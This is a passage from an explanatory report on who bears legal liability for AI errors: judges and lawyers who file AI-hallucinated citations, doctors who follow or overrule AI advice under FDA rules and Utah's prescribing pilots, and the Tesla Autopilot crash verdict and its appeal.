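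Senator Chuck Grassley demanded an explanation, and that October both judges acknowledged in letters to him that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT against the judge's policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals put his AI policy in writing, and Wingate added a second reviewer and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cited.

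Neither judge was fined, since Rule 11 applies to lawyers and litigants. Other judges handle complaints about federal judges under a separate system, and the main remedy for a bad order is to correct or appeal it. The contrast with *LNU* is uncomfortable because an unauthorized assistant, an AI ban and a skipped review did not excuse the immigration lawyers, yet similar facts made up nearly all of the judges' explanation. To their credit, the judges corrected their orders within days of learning about the errors. But a judge's order is binding, unlike a brief, so there is a good argument for holding judges to at least the same standard of disclosure as lawyers.

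### Are the penalties working?

Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It doesn't count fake citations that nobody noticed, and many entries record only a warning. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

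Most of the database's US entries (885 of 1,492 on 12 October) involved people representing themselves. But entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Bush interpreted this sort of growth as a failure of deterrence, but it has at least two other possible causes. More lawyers now use AI, and more judges and opponents look for its mistakes. If, hypothetically, use grew twentyfold while fake citations grew tenfold, lawyers would be getting more careful even as the count rose. Surveys cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) suggest that the number of users alone doesn't explain the recent growth. The share of law firms' summer associates using AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year, while US entries involving lawyers roughly doubled. But the surveys don't show how much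 more each person used it, and nobody has measured how much harder courts are looking.

The worldwide count has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. The latest figures will probably rise somewhat as more decisions reach the database, but the decline looks real.

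It is too early to credit the large penalties of 2026 with any effect. The database records decisions, which often come months after the filings. Aycock, for example, sanctioned the *Withers* lawyers in June 2026 for briefs from the previous November. Many of the third quarter's decisions must therefore concern briefs written before the *LNU* suspensions, and some must concern briefs written before *Whiting*.

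The evidence on better tools is also mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested several OpenAI models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its citations, a significantly higher rate than some earlier models. Newer models also tended to cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. But GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about the tools lawyers were using by late 2026.

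Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio estimates one documented case for every 41,000 US lawsuits filed since the start of 2023. This is reassuring about the courts' total workload but not about the risk of using AI, because the estimate includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI and leaves out fake citations that nobody caught.

### What the lawyer's duty means for vendors

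A strict personal duty has several advantages. The lawyer can easily prevent the error, and the court doesn't have to investigate how a piece of software works. Often it couldn't, since Charlotin's data doesn't identify the tool in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The same duty also covers mistakes that people make without AI.

Rule 11 also applies to people without a lawyer, but it works less well for them because they have no licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case or understand it once they find it. Free tools can help with looking up cases. Hicks's organization, the Free Law Project, offers some that check citations against real court records.

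The duty also puts little direct pressure on vendors. No vendor was a party to any of the cases described here, and no court ordered one to contribute to a penalty. The pressure vendors do face comes from customers, who may abandon a product that has embarrassed them. But other customers can't learn from the episode if the order doesn't name the product. The Ninth Circuit's requirement that the *LNU* firm name its AI tools would help if courts applied it more widely.

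Vendors also have some control over what counts as an error. *Hallucination‐Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) reports that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers in 2024 tests, including answers that cited a real case for something it doesn't say. The Ninth Circuit noted that vendors of popular legal AI tools apparently count only made-up cases. It agreed with the researchers that this is "plainly irrational", since a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would then have a perfect record. Misread cases are also harder for a busy lawyer to catch than invented ones, so the argument that the user can easily prevent the error is weakest for the type of error the tools still make most often.

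It is unclear whether any sanctioned lawyer has recovered money from a vendor. Such a claim would be hard to win. The vendor could rely on its disclaimers and damages cap, and argue that the lawyer caused the loss by ignoring a duty every lawyer knows. Courts may also be reluctant to let lawyers pass on a fine meant to punish them personally. A client who lost a case because of a fake citation would more naturally sue the lawyer for malpractice, and the lawyer's insurer might then seek reimbursement from the vendor.

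A lawyer's claim against the vendor would be stronger if the vendor had promised to check the citations. The State Farm lawyer thought her platform verified its own citations. If a salesperson or an advertisement had told her so, she could argue that the vendor misrepresented its product, and it would be harder for the vendor to respond that she should have checked them herself.

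## Doctors who follow or overrule AI advice

A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a few minutes, but a doctor who doubts an AI system's advice about a drug often has no such check, because the right answer may depend on how one patient responds to it. Doctors are still responsible for their decisions, much as lawyers are for their briefs. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI that explains its advice, one doctor told interviewers, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me."

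### Malpractice and the learned intermediary

To win a malpractice suit, a patient must prove that the doctor caused an injury by doing something a reasonably careful doctor would not have done in the same circumstances. Courts used to tie this standard closely to what doctors customarily do. They now look more at what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. An AI system's advice is part of the circumstances, so either side can use it as evidence, but the doctor's decision must still have been reasonable.

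Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn of a product's risks by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks for that person. If the maker of a blood thinner warns doctors that it is dangerous with a certain antifungal, and a doctor carelessly prescribes both, the patient's claim is mainly against the doctor.

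Few cases have required courts to apply the doctrine to AI advice. A vendor could argue that it warned the hospital's doctors about the system's weaknesses and had no further duty to the patient. However, the doctrine covers only failures to warn, so it does not protect a vendor whose product is badly designed. The warning also has to be adequate, and a radiologist who is told only that the software "may make mistakes" does not know which scans to read twice.

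### Software that escapes device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and often reviews them before they go on sale. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

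- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

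A program that reads a patient's chart and suggests three antibiotics, with the relevant guideline beside each, could meet all four criteria. A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan fails the first criterion even if it explains its results well, so radiology AI generally remains a regulated device.

The criteria depend on what the software is intended to do, and a vendor's own description is important evidence of that. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, advises clients that "intended use and marketing still drive risk." Another firm, Katten, recommends software that "offers options rather than commands" in its *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. A vendor may therefore avoid device regulation by presenting its model as support for a doctor's judgment, but probably can't if it sells the same model as an automatic prescriber. Describing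 the model as support also helps the vendor if a patient sues, because the vendor can argue that the doctor saw the reasons and made the decision.

A vendor can't get the exemption just by choosing the right words, because it must also give doctors enough information to review the advice. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the disclosure demands in the FDA's 2022 guidance seem "virtually impossible to meet". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA also holds that a doctor may not be able to review the basis of advice intended for a time-critical decision. But the agency did not settle which decisions are time-critical.

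In January 2026 the FDA also became more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. It said it would generally not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it left undefined, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This makes sense if only one treatment is acceptable, but a doctor who sees one answer has less to choose between than a doctor who sees three, and so is a little further from the role on which the exemption is based.

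Doctors want to see the basis for AI advice. All the physicians interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted an AI drug recommendation tool to let them compare its advice with trusted sources, such as society guidelines and randomized trials. They would not assume that the tool followed best practice. The FDA's test concerns whether a doctor could review the basis for the advice, but a doctor with eight minutes for each patient may not do so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes skipping the review more likely.

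### The same advice can create two lawsuits

A doctor can follow or reject the AI's advice, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows it** | The patient probably gets good care, and a claim is unlikely to succeed. | The patient may suffer harm. The doctor may be liable if a careful colleague would have noticed the mistake. The vendor can say that the doctor decided. |
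| **Doctor rejects it** | The patient may suffer harm. The doctor may be liable, and the system's log may show that the right answer was on the screen. | The doctor has protected the patient. A claim is unlikely, and few people will ever hear about it. |

A doctor has to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice without knowing whether it is right. Suppose the system recommends an unusually high dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. If her oncologist gives that dose and it damages her nerves, her lawyer can call an expert to testify that careful oncologists give the standard dose. If the oncologist gives the standard dose and the cancer spreads, the lawyer can ask why the hospital bought a system for personalizing doses if its doctors were going to ignore it. Either argument might fail, since a reasonable decision can end badly. But the oncologist can't avoid both risks,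 and writing down the reasons for the decision creates evidence that either side might use. One of the physicians interviewed in 2025 worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability.

### What mock jurors think of the oncologist

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would push doctors to ignore personalized AI advice, because standard care is easier to defend. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard,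 they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with a case about a chemotherapy dose. They also recruited German adults and physicians from four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

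| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper gives 60.07 for the highest of the physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

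In the American data, physicians who gave the same dose scored 0.42 points higher when they followed the AI's advice than when they went against it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Physicians who gave the standard dose also scored about 0.3 points higher than those who gave the nonstandard dose, whether or not the AI agreed. A physician who receives nonstandard advice must give up one of these advantages, which explains why accepting and rejecting it lead to similar scores.

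Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The replication supports this, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the middle of the scale. But the researchers defined "equivalent" loosely, allowing a gap of about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71 points between accepting and rejecting standard advice in the US sample. For nonstandard advice, the American results are consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.4 points, and those from the smaller physician sample with a gap of nearly 0.7. The team also excluded almost half of the Americans for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Participants rated how reasonable the decisions were, and a jury's verdict could differ from those ratings.

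### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

The chemotherapy studies don't establish whether the AI was objectively right. A 2025 trial in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues used cases with a clear answer, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They divided 1,334 US adults among five groups, varying whether the radiologist used AI and whether the AI agreed. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by the radiology AI vendor AZmed. Radiologists fared better when the AI had missed the problem too. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without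 AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less severely when told how often the AI was wrong. This seems fair. Suppose a system flags 50 scans and 45 are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismisses those 45 but also dismisses one real bleed has made a serious mistake, though not by ignoring a reliable warning. A juror who hears only about the bleed will probably assume the system is much more accurate than it is.

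The same team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who had read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, but only 53% thought so when the radiologist had read it twice and still missed the bleed.

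Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Radiology Business for *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to buy an AI product, how doctors should work with it and whether to settle a case. A second reading may be worth requiring if it catches more bleeds, but if it mainly impresses juries, the hospital will be using the time the AI was supposed to save to protect itself from lawsuits.

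These experiments give doctors a legal reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. This is a problem for a system that relies on doctors to overrule bad advice. Publishing the AI's error rates would help, because a doctor who rejects advice from an AI with many false alarms could show those rates to the jury.

### The RISE Act

On 12 June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081). The bill would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client.

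To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before release. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including any that users normally can't see. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave written reasons. It would also have to describe the product's known failures clearly to professionals, and update everything within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm that the missing update caused. Developers that acted recklessly or committed fraud would get no protection.

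The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Lummis introduced it. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025 but had not become law by then, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

Lummis argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that different rules in each state discourage investment. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office says that under her bill, professionals would remain "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make." The disclosure requirements are the best part of the bill. A doctor can't sensibly supervise a system whose instructions nobody outside the company has seen, and immunity would give vendors a strong reason to publish them.

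The immunity itself is harder to defend. The bill defines an error to include false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". That covers much of what would count as negligence, so the bill would protect careless vendors as long as they published the right documents and weren't reckless. It would also override state law and go well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine, which leaves patients free to sue over a badly designed product.

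Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose for patients with a rare kidney condition. A doctor checks the dose against the usual references, finds nothing wrong and prescribes it. Because the doctor was careful, the patient can't win a malpractice claim. Under the RISE Act, the patient probably couldn't recover damages from the vendor either. Even if a model card had reported the system's average accuracy, the doctor couldn't have known from it that this patient's dose was wrong.

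### Utah's prescribing pilots

The RISE Act assumes that a professional is using the AI, but Utah is testing systems in which the professional gradually does less. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a licensing agency can agree to waive particular state rules for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions.

The office signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a health technology company, and the pilot became public in January 2026. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the prescription label, asks about symptoms and side effects, and looks for drug interactions. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

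Under the original plan, a doctor would approve each renewal in advance for the first 250 patients and review each one afterwards for the next 1,000. Doctors would then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first stage by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately.

In a letter on 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason holds for the first stage but not for the later ones. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such pilots make human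 review "episodic rather than continuous". Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilots, nevertheless said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

Doctronic says its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Fortune (2026) reports. The company's proposal to the state takes that figure from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which is a different task from renewing a familiar medicine. The figure refers to treatment plans, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases. The office received no reports of serious safety incidents in the pilot's first three months, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, although outside testers found ways a malicious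 user might exploit the system.

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Adults upload photographs of their faces and pay $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients and review those for about the next 500 after the AI has issued them. After that they check only a sample. The state's own description is stricter in places, requiring two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage.

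### Who pays in Utah

Utah suspended some licensing rules for these companies but left patients' right to sue intact. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Before enrolling anyone, they must either buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello pointed out in the university's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that Doctronic's terms originally disclaimed liability for harm. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes to the terms "to clarify liability".

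On paper, this puts a Utah patient in a much better position than someone who relies on Copilot's consumer terms. Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering its AI, and Fortune reports that the company says the policy holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But an insurer pays only if the company is liable, and the policy doesn't determine whether it is. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Under self-insurance, payment also depends on the company's finances.

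Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, even if that doctor never looked at the case. Doctronic's signed contract with the state, titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), protects some of these doctors from discipline. The licensing division promises not to enforce certain conduct rules against a doctor whose only role is "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance to the public that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

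The waiver is reasonable, since a doctor who only lends a name has nominal control at best. But a patient could still sue that doctor, who could become a moral crumple zone in court. The patient would have more reason to sue Doctronic, which built the AI, runs the service and employs or contracts with the doctors. Doctronic would also struggle to use the learned intermediary doctrine, because no independent doctor stands between its software and the patient. It has promised to cover the state's losses from any claims arising from the pilot.

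Federal law may be a bigger problem for Nolla. The FDA treats photographs as medical images when software analyses them for a medical purpose, and the exemption for decision support covers only software meant for health professionals. An app that prescribes to patients from pictures of their faces therefore looks like a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether Nolla needed FDA permission before starting and, if so, whether the company had obtained it. She also asked whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. Utah's agreement can't settle either question, because the state can waive only its own rules.

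## Driver assistance and the Autopilot name

Utah is still working out how much a doctor must do for the doctor's name on a prescription to mean anything. Road law draws a clearer line. If a car needs a person to watch the road, that person is the driver and is responsible for the driving, even if the software does all the steering. If nobody needs to watch, the law has to hold someone else responsible.

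Most of the industry describes this line with a scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for.

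A driver may not feel much difference between Levels 2 and 3, and the product names do little to distinguish them. Tesla's Autopilot, as sold in 2019, was Level 2. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which regulators in Germany, Nevada and California later approved, is Level 3.

### The manual and the advertisement

Tesla told its customers two different things about Autopilot. In the owner's manual, it warned that Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the screen displayed an instruction to hold the wheel and be ready to take over.

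Tesla had also aired a commercial with the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and the claim that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the footage, and one car crashed during filming, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety."

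Much like the duty to check in Microsoft's consumer terms, the manual gives Tesla something to cite after an accident. But Tesla's marketing went further than calling the product a copilot, suggesting that the supervising driver was a legal formality. The software also let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads where Tesla had told them not to use it.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with the 100-mile drive between his office in Boca Raton and his home in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April he was driving home on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight.

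Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control, but the car kept steering itself. A dashboard alert warned that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The Tesla was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Its sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but no alarm sounded and the emergency brakes did not engage. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

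McGee blamed himself at once, telling the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

### What McGee thought the car would do

McGee testified that he had known that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that spotting stop signs was his job. Yet he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he said at the trial (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

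These answers are compatible, because a driver can accept that he is in charge and still expect the car to catch his mistake if he looks away for a few seconds. An airline captain expects roughly the same of a copilot. Condon reports that the victims' lawyers contrasted "Autopilot" with other carmakers' names, such as "driver assist" and "copilot", which they said kept drivers from relying too much on the technology. "Copilot" makes it clearer that the driver is in command, but it also suggests that the car is watching the road too, and McGee's mistake was to rely on that.

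Before the crash, Autopilot had locked McGee out many times for ignoring repeated warnings to pay attention. Tesla called each lockout a strikeout, and he had 23 in three months, including one on his final drive. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature, whereas a human copilot would presumably have reported a captain who repeatedly stopped paying attention.

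### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacture and misrepresentation claims before trial, as Midpage (2025), a legal research service, notes. The jury therefore didn't decide whether Tesla was liable for misdescribing its cars to McGee. The Autopilot name and Tesla's advertising still came up at trial, largely because the plaintiffs wanted punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defence side, describes Tesla's public statements as central to that part of the trial.

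The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways:

- Tesla did not use geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for.
- The car judged a driver's attention mainly from pressure on the steering wheel, when a camera could have watched the driver.
- The automatic brakes did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane, such as a Tahoe parked beyond the end of the road.

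Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A product's name can matter under the first test, because advertising helps to form what consumers expect, but it has little bearing on the second.

The failure-to-warn claim required the plaintiffs to show that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that better ones would have made a difference. This was hard because Tesla had issued many warnings, and the two sides disputed whether McGee had read the manual at all.

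The link between the marketing and McGee was also weak. Nobody had evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, though he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas hands-free. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings blamed his confusion about Autopilot, but conceded that she had no study showing the name confused users. Bloom also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025).

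### How the jury divided the damages

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the parents' loss at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million.

| | Total loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| Both | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |

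The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought its total damages to $242.57 million. Tesla had earlier refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

Under Florida's comparative fault rules, Tesla owes only its share of the compensation. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial. Unless he or his insurers paid them $86 million, which seems unlikely, the plaintiffs will not receive the full $129 million. English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss. Under that rule, the plaintiffs could have collected all of it from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him.

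Tesla's liability depended heavily on the victims being bystanders. If McGee had been the one hurt, with losses of $1 million, and a jury had divided the blame in the same way, some states would reduce his damages by 67%, to $330,000. Most would give him nothing because he was mainly at fault, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. The same design flaw can therefore cost a company tens of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on who was hurt.

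### Tesla's appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 "would have stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" It also argued that evidence about Musk, other accidents and missing crash data had inflamed the jury.

Judge Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla. In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled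 yet.

On 9 July several business groups filed a joint brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns of a perverse incentive. The plaintiffs said this car needed geofencing and a driver-facing camera because it had Autopilot, though nobody claims that every car needs them, so Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance. If assistance prevents more crashes than it causes, verdicts like this one could lead to more deaths.

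That is a serious argument, but it holds only if the missing safeguards were unavailable in 2019, and at least two of them were available. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. Tesla's own software already limited cars to 45 mph away from highways, so it could detect, at least roughly, when a car had left the roads Autopilot was meant for. Tesla worded its claim carefully, saying that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable 2019 car with *all* the features they wanted. The third feature, braking for objects outside the lane, does look like hindsight, and the Chamber is right that it might have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there.

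Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings thought stricter lockouts would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would already have lost access to Autopilot that day. This is plausible given his 23 strikeouts, but it cannot be tested.

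The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about Autopilot. The Chamber argues that the facts were nearly identical and that federal courts must follow the state court's interpretation of Florida law. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. This argument is weaker because a company can be responsible for a third of an accident and still have behaved very badly.

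Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which figure to triple. Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla would use only its own $42.57 million share, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. In the Chamber's example, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages under Bloom's method.

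Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation it owes. The main possible results, in millions of dollars, are:

| Result on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Florida's cap applies to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal compensation | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
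| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| Tesla isn't liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla also wants the compensatory damages reduced, and the court could order a new trial instead. If the court removes all the punitive damages, Tesla will owe less than the $60 million settlement it rejected.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver assistance systems died in committee in March 2026. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, notes that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations over crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had previously called its failure to produce the data a mistake.

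Other Autopilot cases have not resolved the question. Tesla settled another lawsuit over a death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If the Eleventh Circuit accepts Tesla's argument about McGee's accelerator, the ruling will help the company in cases like the Texas one.

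### California's ruling on the name

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat."

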